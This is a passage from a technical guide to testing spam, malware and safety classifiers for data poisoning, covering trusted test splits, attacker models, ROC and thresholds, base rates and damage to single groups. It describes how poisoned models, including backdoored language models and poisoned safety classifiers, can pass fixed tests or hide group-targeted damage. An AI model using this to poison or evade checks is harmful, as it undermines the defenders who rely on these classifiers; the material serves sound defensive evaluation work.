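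Without any comparison, a tester can only check the classifier against a fixed requirement, such as a minimum detection rate. This can show that the classifier isn't good enough, but not whether poisoning is the cause.

### Trusted and time-ordered test data

Test items that carry the attacker's labels can hide the damage, so the tester needs data from a source the attacker couldn't reach, with labels assigned independently of the training labels. Arp and colleagues advise setting test data aside early and storing it separately until the final evaluation. The tester also needs a separate trusted set for choosing thresholds, because tuning them on the test data makes the classifier look better than it will be in use.

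Near-duplicates weaken this separation. Spam campaigns send thousands of nearly identical messages, and malware comes in families of closely related variants. If one variant is in the training set, the detector may recognise the others without having learned anything that helps it detect a new family. So all messages from one campaign, or all files from one family, should go on the same side of the split.

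Threats also change over time. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters with 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. It tested Drebin, a linear model, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. It scored both by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

| How the training and test apps relate in time | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
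|---|---|---|
| All years mixed in both sets | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All training apps older than all test apps | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The last row is the realistic one, and its scores are roughly half those of the mixed test. Kan and colleagues derive three rules from such results. Every training item must be older than every test item. Harmful and harmless test items must come from the same period, or the test may measure how well the detector tells old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in real use. When they trained Drebin mostly on malware and kept the time order realistic, its F1 score was 0.39 on a test set with 10% malware and 0.80 on one with 90%.

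Taking harmless and malicious items from different sources does similar harm. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app markets, and it detected 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, Drebin detected only 84.6% of it, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the first experiment, Google Play's web address was one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless.

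Keeping track of time also matters in poisoning tests because a classifier can get worse with age without being attacked, as the Android detectors did. A tester who compares a suspect model's results on this month's messages with a reference model's results on last year's could mistake this decline for poisoning. Both models must be trained on data from the same period and tested on the same items.

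These requirements can conflict. The newest messages make the most realistic test, but their labels are the least settled, because antivirus results and human reviewers' judgments may change over the following weeks. Arp and colleagues suggest waiting until the labels are stable. They also warn against removing items with uncertain labels from the test set, since a deployed classifier has to classify them too. Kan and colleagues did remove such items, to be fair to detectors designed around other labelling rules. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the rest, about 9% of the collection. In a poisoning test, keeping the uncertain items and reporting them separately seems better, because a few wrong answers among disputed cases would be easy to overlook.

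### Weak, strong and adaptive attackers

A classifier that withstands one attack may fail against a slightly better one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on defences against backdoors, reports that researchers tested the vast majority of defences only against outdated attacks in which the attacker controls the labels. They evaluated over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain small images that are easy to classify. The survey recommends testing on harder data, against more varied attacks and against attackers who adapt to the defence.

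A weak attacker, who assigns wrong labels at random, is useful for checking the measurements. If many random errors have no visible effect, the test may be too insensitive to detect anything. A strong attacker knows the training data and the algorithm and uses that knowledge to choose the poison. An adaptive attacker also knows the test and looks for damage it won't detect. For example, an adaptive attacker facing the defence that Nelson and colleagues used to screen training messages would have targeted a single future email from the start.

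A separate team can simulate an adaptive attacker by poisoning models within the agreed limits, knowing the evaluation plan but not the test items. The testers receive a mixture of clean and poisoned models without knowing which is which. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that fixed robustness tests may miss a poisoned safety classifier, though they add that human testers who adapt their attacks might notice more.

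The results are easiest to read as a damage curve, which plots the harm against the attacker's strength. For a filter, the damage from a poisoned messages can be written as

damage(a) = TPR(0) − TPR(a)

where TPR(0) is the average detection rate of the reference models and TPR(a) is the average for models trained with a poisoned messages. The rule for choosing thresholds must be the same for both. There should be one curve for each type of attacker, and a matching set for the false positive rate.

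A designer who looks only at performance without poison, a single point on the curve, may choose the more fragile detector. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of a parameter that controls how tightly an intrusion detector fits individual training packets. They trained it on 20,000 normal packets from one day and tested it on 20,000 from the next day plus 205 malicious ones. The tighter setting was slightly better without poison, but with about 1% poison, or roughly 200 packets, it was the worse of the two, and its performance kept falling as poison increased. The looser setting's performance barely changed until poison exceeded 30% of the training set.

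That curve shows what the researchers deliberately chose as the attacker's best case, in which the poisoned packets had exactly the same features as the malicious packets in the test set. At the highest dose, each of those 205 malicious packets appeared in the poison nearly 100 times on average. It's reasonable to assume that attackers know which intrusions they plan to attempt, but the curve does not show how the two settings compare when later intrusions only resemble the poison. A second curve, with different intrusions for poisoning and testing, would show that.

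Even a thorough set of curves covers only the attacks someone tried. A better attacker could do more damage at the same dose, so the highest curve is a lower bound on the worst case.

### Measures and pass criteria fixed in advance

The choice of measure can decide which model looks best. Arp and colleagues compared three models that search program code for vulnerabilities. The area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, which summarises performance across all thresholds, was nearly identical for the three models, at 0.982, 0.984 and 0.986. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, however, they detected 89.4%, 81.8% and 96.3% of the vulnerable code. Someone who saw both sets of results before choosing a measure could report either a near tie or a clear winner.

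Checking many measures also produces false alarms. If a clean model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent checks, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A tester who rejects a model for any single failure will therefore reject many clean models, but a tester who waits until after the checks to decide which failures matter may accept a poisoned one. The plan should specify which failures are enough on their own to reject a model and how the others count toward the decision.

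The plan should also specify in advance how to set thresholds, how to treat answers such as "unsure", and what to do when a result is too uncertain to call. Otherwise, a classifier can pass with "no significant difference" simply because the test was too small.

### An evaluation plan for the filter

Suppose the developer of the example filter retrains it every month on 100,000 messages and takes some of the labels from user reports. Someone may have abused those reports, and the developer wants to know whether the latest version is damaged and how much abuse the training procedure can tolerate. The limits below are illustrative, and an operator would set them according to how much harm missed attacks and false alarms would cause.

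| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Attacker's capability | Can add up to 1,600 messages with false labels through user reports. Cannot change the training code, the finished model or the trusted data. |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the features, the learning algorithm and this plan, but not the individual test messages. |
| Errors that count as success | The filter passes harmful messages: in general, in one language or of one type, or when they carry a trigger. Flagging legitimate mail counts as a separate goal. |
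| Amounts of poison | 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 messages, each added to 25,000 and to 100,000 clean messages. Report the number, the share of all messages and the share of the class under attack. |
| Reference models | Five for each dataset size, with the suspect model's code and settings. Replace user-reported messages with staff-labelled ones from the same months. |
| Trusted data | Messages that staff collect and label from the month after the training period, with harmful and harmless ones from the same mail servers. Use one half to set thresholds and the other for the final test. Keep each campaign in one half, and remove messages that nearly match any in the training data. |
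| Simulated attackers | Random false labels; a strong attacker who also knows the training data; a separate team that tries to get poisoned models past this plan. With five training runs per condition, this makes 120 poisoned models and 10 reference models. Check before starting whether five runs and the available test messages are enough. |
| Thresholds | For each model, the score above which it flags 1% of the harmless threshold-setting messages. |
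| Measures | Detection rate and false positive rate, overall and for each language and message type; attack success rate beside the clean floor; damage curves for each simulated attacker. |
| Pass criteria for the suspect model | Detection rate at most 5 points below the reference average overall and at most 10 points below it in any group; false positive rate no higher than 1.5%; no trigger found that raises the attack success rate more than 10 points above the clean floor. Failing any one of these blocks release. |
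| Pass criterion for the training procedure | With up to 400 poisoned messages in the full-size dataset, the average detection rate stays at or above 80% against every simulated attacker. |
| Unclear results | If the margin of error includes a limit, collect more data or train more models. Do not count the result as a pass. |
| Changes to the plan | Record each change with its date and reason. After anyone has seen the test results, a new criterion requires new test data. |

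## Reporting detection rate and false positive rate at a stated threshold

A filter that ignores its input can still have a perfect detection rate, if it flags everything, or a perfect false positive rate, if it passes everything. The University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a lecture on systems that watch for break-ins, makes the same point: it is easy to catch every attack or never to raise a false alarm, and hard to do both. (The lecture calls the first property "accurate" and the second "precise", which are not the usual meanings of accuracy and precision.)

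The two rates mean something only as a pair, and both must come from the same model at the same threshold. To see why, suppose the example filter's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with mean 0 for harmless messages, mean 3.61 for harmful ones and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A threshold t then gives

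TPR = Φ(3.61 − t)

FPR = Φ(−t)

At t = 2.33, the filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. At t = 1, it catches 99.5% of harmful messages but also flags 15.9% of harmless ones. At t = 4, it flags only 0.003% of harmless messages but catches only 35% of harmful ones. A report that combined the 99.5% with the 0.003% would be misleading, because the filter doesn't achieve both rates at any single threshold.

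Pairing a detection rate with a false positive rate from a different threshold is easy to avoid when the two thresholds are shown side by side. A similar mismatch is harder to notice when a study trains several models and picks the best value of each measure, or averages one measure over all runs and takes another from a single run. Ajmal and colleagues did the latter when reporting results for their intrusion detector.

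### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the filter passes everything, and ends at (1, 1), where the filter flags everything. A rule that ignores its input and flags a random share q of messages lies at (q, q), on the diagonal between those two points.

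The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for scores that carry no information. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means d apart,

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

which for d = 3.61 gives 0.995.

The AUC gives equal weight to all false positive rates, most of which no operator would accept. The part of the plot below a false positive rate of 1% is one hundredth of its area, so a classifier can do badly there and still have a high AUC. The vulnerability detectors that Arp and colleagues compared had almost the same AUC but very different detection rates at a low false positive rate.

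*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that fill in many masked words at once instead of adding one word after another. It tests detectors that score each prompt by how likely it is to contain a trigger, using 100 prompts with a trigger and the same 100 without it. One detector bases its score on how improbable the prompt's words are under the model. It had an AUC of 0.908 on one backdoored model and 0.888 on another. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 47% of the triggered prompts on the first model and 62% on the second. The detector therefore did better on the first model by AUC, but better on the second by detection rate at that false positive rate.

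*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) measures only the useful part of the ROC curve, taking the area under it up to a false positive rate of 1% and rescaling it so that a perfect detector scores 1. The detection rate at one fixed, low false positive rate is easier to interpret, because it describes a filter that someone could run. The tester should set the false positive rate at a level the operator would tolerate.

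### Keeping the threshold or refitting it

Poisoning may shift a filter's scores, make them less informative, or do both. The table shows the example filter before poisoning and after three simple kinds of damage. "Kept" means the threshold stays at 2.33. "Refitted" means the tester moves it until the filter again flags 1% of harmless messages.

| Change in scores | TPR, kept | FPR, kept | Accuracy at 1% prevalence, kept | TPR, refitted | AUC |
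|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 98.9% | 90% | 0.995 |
| All raised by 2.5 | 99.99% | 57% | 43.8% | 90% | 0.995 |
| All lowered by 2.5 | 11% | below 0.001% | 99.1% | 90% | 0.995 |
| Only harmful scores lowered by 2.5 | 11% | 1% | 98.1% | 11% | 0.784 |

Raising every score makes users lose more than half of their legitimate mail. Lowering every score lets 89% of attacks through, yet accuracy goes up because the filter raises almost no false alarms. Precision also rises, from 47.6% to 99.9%. The AUC stays at 0.995 in both cases, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the order of the scores.

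In the last row, the scores of harmful messages have moved into the range of the harmless ones, and changing the threshold cannot separate them again. To catch 90% of attacks again, the operator would have to flag 57% of harmless mail.

Rates at the kept threshold show what users experience until someone intervenes, but a tester who reports only those can't tell whether a detection rate of 11% calls for a new threshold or a new model. Refitting the threshold helps answer that, because it shows how well the model can still discriminate. However, a tester who reports only the refitted results will find nothing wrong with either shifted filter. The evaluation plan in the previous section has this weakness because it refits the threshold for every model, so it should also record the detection and false positive rates at the threshold in use.

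The one exception is for operators that recalibrate the threshold automatically after each retraining, so their users never encounter the old one. The tester should then recalibrate with the operator's own procedure and data, and report the result as the deployed operating point.

Real poisoning rarely moves all scores by the same amount. New thresholds couldn't restore Nelson and colleagues' poisoned spam filter because much of the damage was in the scores themselves. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reports worse damage to a detector that learns a large network's normal traffic and flags departures from it. ROC curves from before and after poisoning showed that moderate poisoning brought the detector close to random guessing. A whole curve supports that claim better than a single bad operating point, which could have come from a shift that a new threshold would fix.

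### Thresholds set on small or contaminated samples

A nominal false positive rate is only a target, and whether the filter meets it depends on the messages the tester used to set the threshold.

Wang and colleagues set their own detector's threshold using 50 clean prompts for each model, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. The threshold is the third-highest of the 50 scores, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above it. A new clean prompt from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51 scores, and the detector flags it if it ranks in the top three. The expected false positive rate is therefore 3/51, or 5.9%. On unpoisoned models, the researchers observed rates between 5.2% and 7.6% in eight settings, with a mean of 6.3%, which is close to the expected rate.

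Those figures are evidently averages, since 7.2% of 50 test prompts isn't a whole number. A single calibration can miss the target by much more. If the scores have no ties, the true false positive rate after one calibration of this kind has a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and nine times in ten it lies between about 1.7% and 12%. Fifty prompts are too few to aim for 1%, because setting the threshold at the highest of the 50 scores still gives an expected rate of 2%. With 999 harmless messages, setting it at the tenth-highest score gives an expected rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

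Attacks mislabeled as harmless can distort a threshold more than chance does. Suppose a tester sets the example filter's threshold to flag ten of 1,000 supposedly harmless messages, but 20 of the 1,000 are attacks that someone reported as legitimate. About half of the 20 attacks score above 3.61, so they make up roughly all ten flagged messages, and the threshold rises from 2.33 to about 3.63. The detection rate falls from 90% to 49%, although the model hasn't changed. The tester would see nothing odd, because the filter still flags exactly 1% of the sample.

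An attacker who can influence the data used to set the threshold may not need to poison the model at all. Refitting a suspect model's threshold on messages from its own training data can't show how well the model still separates the classes, because the attacker may have influenced those messages too. The messages used for refitting have to come from the trusted set.

The "detection rate at a 5% false positive rate" in many papers comes directly from the test ROC curve, so the false positive rate is 5% by construction. This is acceptable for comparing detectors, but it overstates how precisely anyone could hit that rate in use, so the held-out rates that Wang and colleagues publish are also useful.

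### Precision when attacks are rare

Detection rate and false positive rate don't tell an operator how many alarms will be real. That depends on prevalence. Dividing true alarms by false ones turns the precision formula into a relation between odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

The example filter's TPR / FPR is 90, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 90. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to slightly less than even (90 to 99). The next table applies the formula to the filter at two thresholds.

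| Prevalence | Precision at t = 2.33 (TPR 90%, FPR 1%) | Precision at t = 3 (TPR 73%, FPR 0.135%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 84.5% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 5.1% |

People tend to neglect prevalence when they judge an alarm, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considers a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its detection rate to 70% reduces precision to 58%, while raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces it to about 2%.

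Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. At 2% precision, he expected the security officer to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. He assumed the traffic figures, and he based the claim about the officer on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and ships, because he knew of no such experiments in intrusion detection, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on either. Low precision is a serious problem if a person must investigate each alarm, and a smaller one if the system only asks a user to confirm something.

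Some impressive results look weaker under the same arithmetic. Wang and colleagues' detector catches 99.3% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. Only about 17% of its alarms would be real if one prompt in 100 carried a trigger, and about 0.2% if one in 10,000 did.

Axelsson also considered how likely a message is to be harmless if the filter passes it. When attacks are rare, this probability is always high. Before poisoning, 99.9% of the messages that the example filter passes are harmless. After poisoning lowers every score by 2.5, 99.1% still are.

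A report should state the prevalence the operator expects and the precision at that prevalence, calculated from the detection rate and false positive rate. The unit of counting also matters, because the same false positive rate can produce very different numbers of alarms when measured per log record or per email.

### What constant answers score on summary measures

Researchers often condense the error table into one number. Four such measures are common, besides accuracy:

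- Balanced accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2.
- Youden's J is TPR − FPR, which is the same information on a scale where constant rules score 0.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdicts and true labels: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here is how the example filter, its two shifted versions and three rules that ignore their input score at a prevalence of 1%.

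| | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working filter | 94.5% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| All scores raised by 2.5 | 71.6% | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| All scores lowered by 2.5 | 55.6% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flags everything | 50% | 0 | 0.02 | undefined (0/0) |
| Passes everything | 50% | 0 | 0, or undefined | undefined (0/0) |
| Flags a random 10% | 50% on average | 0 on average | about 0.02 | about 0 |

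The MCC of a constant rule is undefined because a factor under the square root in its denominator is zero. For the rule that passes everything, F1 is 0 if computed from counts but undefined if computed from precision, because precision is undefined when a filter raises no alarms. Software often prints 0 in these cases, and an MCC of 0 makes a filter that never raises an alarm look the same as one that raises alarms at random. If the test set contains no harmful messages, the detection rate, balanced accuracy and J are all undefined.

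A rule that gives every input the same label has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a J of 0 on any test set containing both classes, so either metric reveals it. F1 can hide such a rule because it ignores true negatives. If a fraction p of the test set is harmful, a rule that flags everything has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). When 90% of the test set is harmful, that F1 is 0.947, the same as the working filter's.

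The measures also rank the shifted filters differently. J and balanced accuracy are higher for the filter that flags 57% of legitimate mail, while F1 and MCC are higher for the one that misses 89% of attacks. Neither ranking is wrong, but each measure implicitly weights false alarms against missed attacks, and the operator probably never chose that weighting. A summary score is useful for sorting through many models, but it can't replace the two rates.

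### Checking published figures against each other

All these measures come from the same four counts, so a reader can check whether a set of published figures is possible. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to recognise fraudulent insurance claims in a dataset of a million records, with and without 5% of the fraud labels changed. The first four rows below are their results, and the last two are calculated from the reported precision, detection rate and false positive rate.

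| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Detection rate | 88% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Implied prevalence of fraud | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Implied accuracy | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Start with the model trained on clean data. A precision of 0.79 means 3.76 true alarms for each false one. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, true alarms make up 3.76 × 0.005 × (1 − p), or 0.0188 × (1 − p), of all claims. Adding the correctly passed claims gives

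accuracy = (1 − p) × (0.0188 + 0.995) = 0.972

so p is about 4.1%. At that prevalence, a false positive rate of 2.8% guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.959 × 0.972, or 93%, even if the model misses every fraud. An accuracy of 74.5% is impossible.

This comparison assumes the same share of fraudulent claims in both models' test data. Kure and colleagues don't say whether they tested both models on the same data, and their workflow poisons the data before splitting it into training and test sets. But the poisoned model's figures are inconsistent on their own. Its detection rate and false positive rate could produce 74.5% accuracy only if about 45% of claims were fraudulent, and its precision would then be about 93%, not the reported 38%.

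The clean model's figures are also inconsistent. An accuracy of 97.2% with that precision and false positive rate requires a detection rate of about 44%, half the reported 88%. The results are averages of ratios over repeated runs, so they needn't satisfy these equations exactly. But the reported variation between runs is at most three percentage points for any of these measures, too little to explain a gap of 21 points in accuracy.

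Kure and colleagues describe the 74.5% accuracy as deceptively high, given how much fraud the model missed. At a prevalence of 4%, a rule that approves every claim would be 96% accurate, so 74.5% would have been an obvious warning. Poisoning may well have damaged the model, but these figures can't show by how much. Publishing the four counts for each model would have let the researchers or any reader find the error.

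### How a false alarm limit constrains an attacker

The false positive rate can also serve as a defence while a model is learning. Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that averages recent web requests to find a centre and flags any request more than a fixed distance r from it. The detector updates the centre with the requests it accepts. An attacker can send requests just inside the boundary, in the direction of a planned attack, and shift the centre that way until the attack falls within distance r.

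Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the traffic and the detector learns from all harmless requests. The harmless ones keep pulling the centre back, and its expected displacement, measured in units of r, never exceeds ν / (1 − ν). In practice the detector learns only from requests that it accepts. As the centre moves, some harmless requests end up outside the boundary and no longer pull it back, so the attacker gains influence. Each of these requests is also a false alarm. If the operator stops the updates and restores a safe version whenever the false positive rate exceeds a limit α, the bound becomes

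expected displacement ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For α = 0 this is the earlier bound, and for a small α it is only slightly higher.

In the journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov tested this on web requests recorded at a German research institute. They set r so that the initial false positive rate was 0.1%, and found that limiting the rate to 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. One exploit against a Microsoft web server needed a displacement of 0.18. With the limit at 0.5%, the bound on displacement is 0.169 for an attacker who controls 14% of the traffic and 0.196 for one who controls 16%. In simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The exploit closest to normal traffic required less control, succeeding at 6% and failing at 4.5%.

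The protection works because this detector accepts a region of fixed size, which can't move towards an attack without excluding some harmless requests. This isn't guaranteed for other classifiers. The example filter with all scores lowered by 2.5 raises almost no false alarms, so it would stay below any limit while missing 89% of attacks. An operator who relies on a false alarm limit also needs to check the detection rate regularly on known harmful items. The bound also assumes that harmless traffic stays the same on average. If it drifts, false alarms may rise without an attacker, and a strict limit would stop the detector from adapting when it needs to.

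### A results table

The table below is a template for comparing a suspect model with a reference model. For illustration, it assumes that poisoning has lowered the example filter's scores by 1 for harmless messages and by 2 for harmful ones, which also narrows the gap between the two groups. The counts are rounded expected values for a trusted test set of 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages.

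| | Reference model | Suspect model, threshold kept | Suspect model, threshold refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Basis of threshold | 1% FPR on 999 trusted harmless messages | Value in use | 1% FPR on the same 999 messages |
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 236 of 1,000 | 610 of 1,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 100 of 10,000 | 4 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
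| Detection rate | 90.0% | 23.6% | 61.0% |
| False positive rate | 1.00% | 0.04% | 1.00% |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 48% | 86% | 38% |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.968 |

At the threshold in use, the suspect model's detection rate is 66 points below the reference model's, although the AUC has fallen by less than 0.03. Refitting the threshold recovers 37 of those points but raises the number of false alarms to its old level. The other 29 points are lost because the model is worse at telling the classes apart, and only retraining on clean data or repairing the model could restore them.

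## Measuring damage confined to one class, group or target

The rates in the results table average over all harmful or all harmless messages, so damage to a small group can disappear in them. Suppose poisoning makes the example filter flag every harmless message in one group, such as mail in one language, while its false positive rate elsewhere stays at 1%. If the group makes up a share w of harmless mail, then

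overall FPR = w × 100% + (1 − w) × 1%

For a group that makes up 2% of harmless mail, the overall false alarm rate is 2.98%, which exceeds the 1.5% limit in the evaluation plan. For a group that makes up 0.2%, the rate is 1.20%, which is within the limit. On a test set of 10,000 harmless messages, a 1.20% rate means 120 false alarms instead of 100, a difference small enough to be chance.

Refitting the threshold removes even this trace. If everything in the smaller group scores very high, a threshold that flags 1% of all harmless mail can flag only 0.8% of the rest. The threshold therefore rises from 2.33 to about 2.41, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 88.5%. The overall false positive rate returns to exactly 1%, but the filter still blocks the whole group.

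Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that a poisoned safety classifier can flag nearly all prompts in one harmless category while flagging few in others.

### Error rates for each class and group

For a classifier with several classes, the error table becomes a full confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. Each row gives the recall for one class, which would have exposed the missed trucks in *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), the vehicle study.

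Recall alone does not show where the errors went. Here is one row of the matrix, for 100 phishing messages, from a hypothetical mail filter and two poisoned versions of it:

| | Called phishing | Called spam | Called legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Suspect model A | 35 | 61 | 4 |
| Suspect model B | 35 | 6 | 59 |

Both suspect models have a recall of 35%, but model A keeps nearly all phishing out of the inbox, while model B lets more than half of it through.

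The same approach works for groups that cut across the classes, such as messages on one topic, from one source, in one format or naming one company. Each group needs its own detection rate and false positive rate, alongside those of the reference model. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, express this comparison as two differences:

target damage = Pr[poisoned model errs | item in group] − Pr[reference model errs | item in group]

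collateral damage = Pr[poisoned model errs | item outside group] − Pr[reference model errs | item outside group]

An attacker who wants to ruin one group unnoticed needs high target damage and low collateral damage.

Even a clean model classifies many groups poorly. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, divided census records into 4,338 overlapping groups by attributes such as education and type of work. They counted an attack as successful if an income-prediction model misclassified at least half of a group. The clean model already misclassified at least half of each of 1,602 groups (37%), and they excluded these groups.

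### How poisoning damages one group

Jagielski and colleagues introduced subpopulation poisoning, which falls between damaging a whole classifier and targeting a few known items. The attacker adds mislabelled examples from one group, and the damage extends to new members of that group without any trigger. In one experiment, the researchers used a neural network's internal representations to sort CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters, then attacked the clusters. When they added as many poisoned images as the target cluster contained, accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points (the target damage). Accuracy on images outside the target cluster fell by an average of 1.3 points (the collateral damage). An average cluster holds 1% of the images, so losing 61.6 points there would lower overall accuracy by about 0.6 points, less than the collateral damage did.

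The paper's largest figures need some caution. The researchers chose the worst-hit groups using the same test items on which they measured the damage, which favours groups with unlucky errors. Some groups also appear to be tiny. In a set of face photographs, the worst target damage at three increasing amounts of poison was 22.2%, 22.2% and 55.6%, which matches two, two and five errors in nine photographs. The averages over five or ten groups are more reliable, and still show large damage on three of the four datasets with the smaller models. The exception was film reviews, where the smaller model lost only 2.9 points on average in its five worst groups when the amount of poison equalled the group's size.

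Groups also differ in how much poisoning it takes to make a model misclassify them. Rose and colleagues measured the difficulty of attacking a group as the smallest number of poisoned examples that made a linear classifier misclassify half of it, divided by the number of clean examples. In one artificial dataset with well-separated classes, this ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% across four groups. Neither a group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted its difficulty. The best predictor was how much worse a model has to fit the clean data to misclassify the group. A group is easier to attack if a model can misclassify it without changing its other predictions.

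A tester therefore can't skip a group just because the reference model classifies it well. This result comes from linear models, but Jagielski and colleagues found that larger neural networks were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones, perhaps because they learn more group-specific rules.

### Choosing the groups

The tester should choose the first groups to measure from the evaluation plan's description of the attacker. If a competitor might want to block a company's mail, the tester should measure errors on messages that name that company. If an attacker wants to deliver a particular kind of malware, the tester should measure the detection rate for that kind separately.

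Deployment data can suggest other groups to test. The tester can use logs to find which languages, file formats and senders the filter handles, and user complaints may point to a group on which it has recently started to fail. Random sampling will miss rare groups, so the tester should deliberately collect enough messages from each group. When calculating overall rates, the tester must then weight each group by its share of real traffic.

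Automatic search, called slice discovery, can find groups that nobody listed. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a coherent group whose average loss, or error, exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin. The search needs trusted data that the model did not train on, because a neural network may fit its training data almost perfectly.

Some tools search recorded attributes for frequently occurring combinations with high error rates, and *VISLIX* (2025) lists several of them. The number of candidates grows quickly. Ten attributes with five values each produce 16,175 groups defined by one, two or three attributes. Other tools cluster items by the model's internal representations, which works without recorded attributes but can produce groups that are hard to interpret. *HiBug2* (2025) cites several studies in which such clusters were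 often incoherent, and instead uses a large model to label the attributes before it forms groups.

It makes sense to look for poisoning by searching for changed answers instead of errors. The tester runs the suspect and reference models on the same messages, keeps those on which they disagree, and looks for attributes or clusters overrepresented among them. This excludes weaknesses that both models share. It also works on unlabelled traffic, so people need to label only the disagreements. Two clean models trained from different starting points will disagree too, so the tester should run the same search on a pair of reference models to measure ordinary variation.

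Published scores for these tools provide limited evidence that they would find a poisoned group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses Precision@10 to measure how well tools recover known error groups. For each known group, this is the share of the ten top-ranked items in the best-matching discovered group that belong to the known group. A tool can score 100% by finding ten members of a group of 500, so *CB-SLICE* also reports how much of the known group the discovered one covers. Most benchmarks involve image classification and simple misleading cues, according to *GH-ESD* (2025), not groups that an attacker chose to be hard to find. A more relevant test would be to poison a model against a known group and check whether the tool finds that group.

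### False alarms from many comparisons

If a tester compares a classifier with the reference model on 200 undamaged groups at the 5% significance level, about 10 groups will look damaged by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, here 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. The chance of even one false alarm among the 200 groups is then at most 5%, whether or not the groups overlap.

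The drawback is lower sensitivity. Suppose each group contains 100 harmless messages and the reference model's false positive rate is known to be 1%. The table shows how many flagged messages a group needs before the tester calls it damaged, and how often the test would detect a rise in the group's true rate to 5%.

| Test | Flagged messages needed | Chance of a false alarm in one group | Chance of noticing a rise to 5% |
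|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 4 | 1.8% | 74% |
| Bonferroni, 200 groups | 7 | 0.007% | 23% |
| Bonferroni, 10 groups | 5 | 0.34% | 56% |

The uncorrected test gives fewer than 10 false alarms here because the count of flagged messages must be a whole number, and a threshold of only three would raise the false-alarm rate above 5%.

The correction mainly makes partial damage harder to detect, and a completely ruined group is still easy to find. At a 1% flag rate, the probability that a model flags both of two unrelated messages from a group by chance is 1 in 10,000, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.00025.

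The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more sensitive because it accepts some false alarms. For each group, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the group is undamaged, and sorts the m values from smallest to largest. The tester then finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ k × q / m

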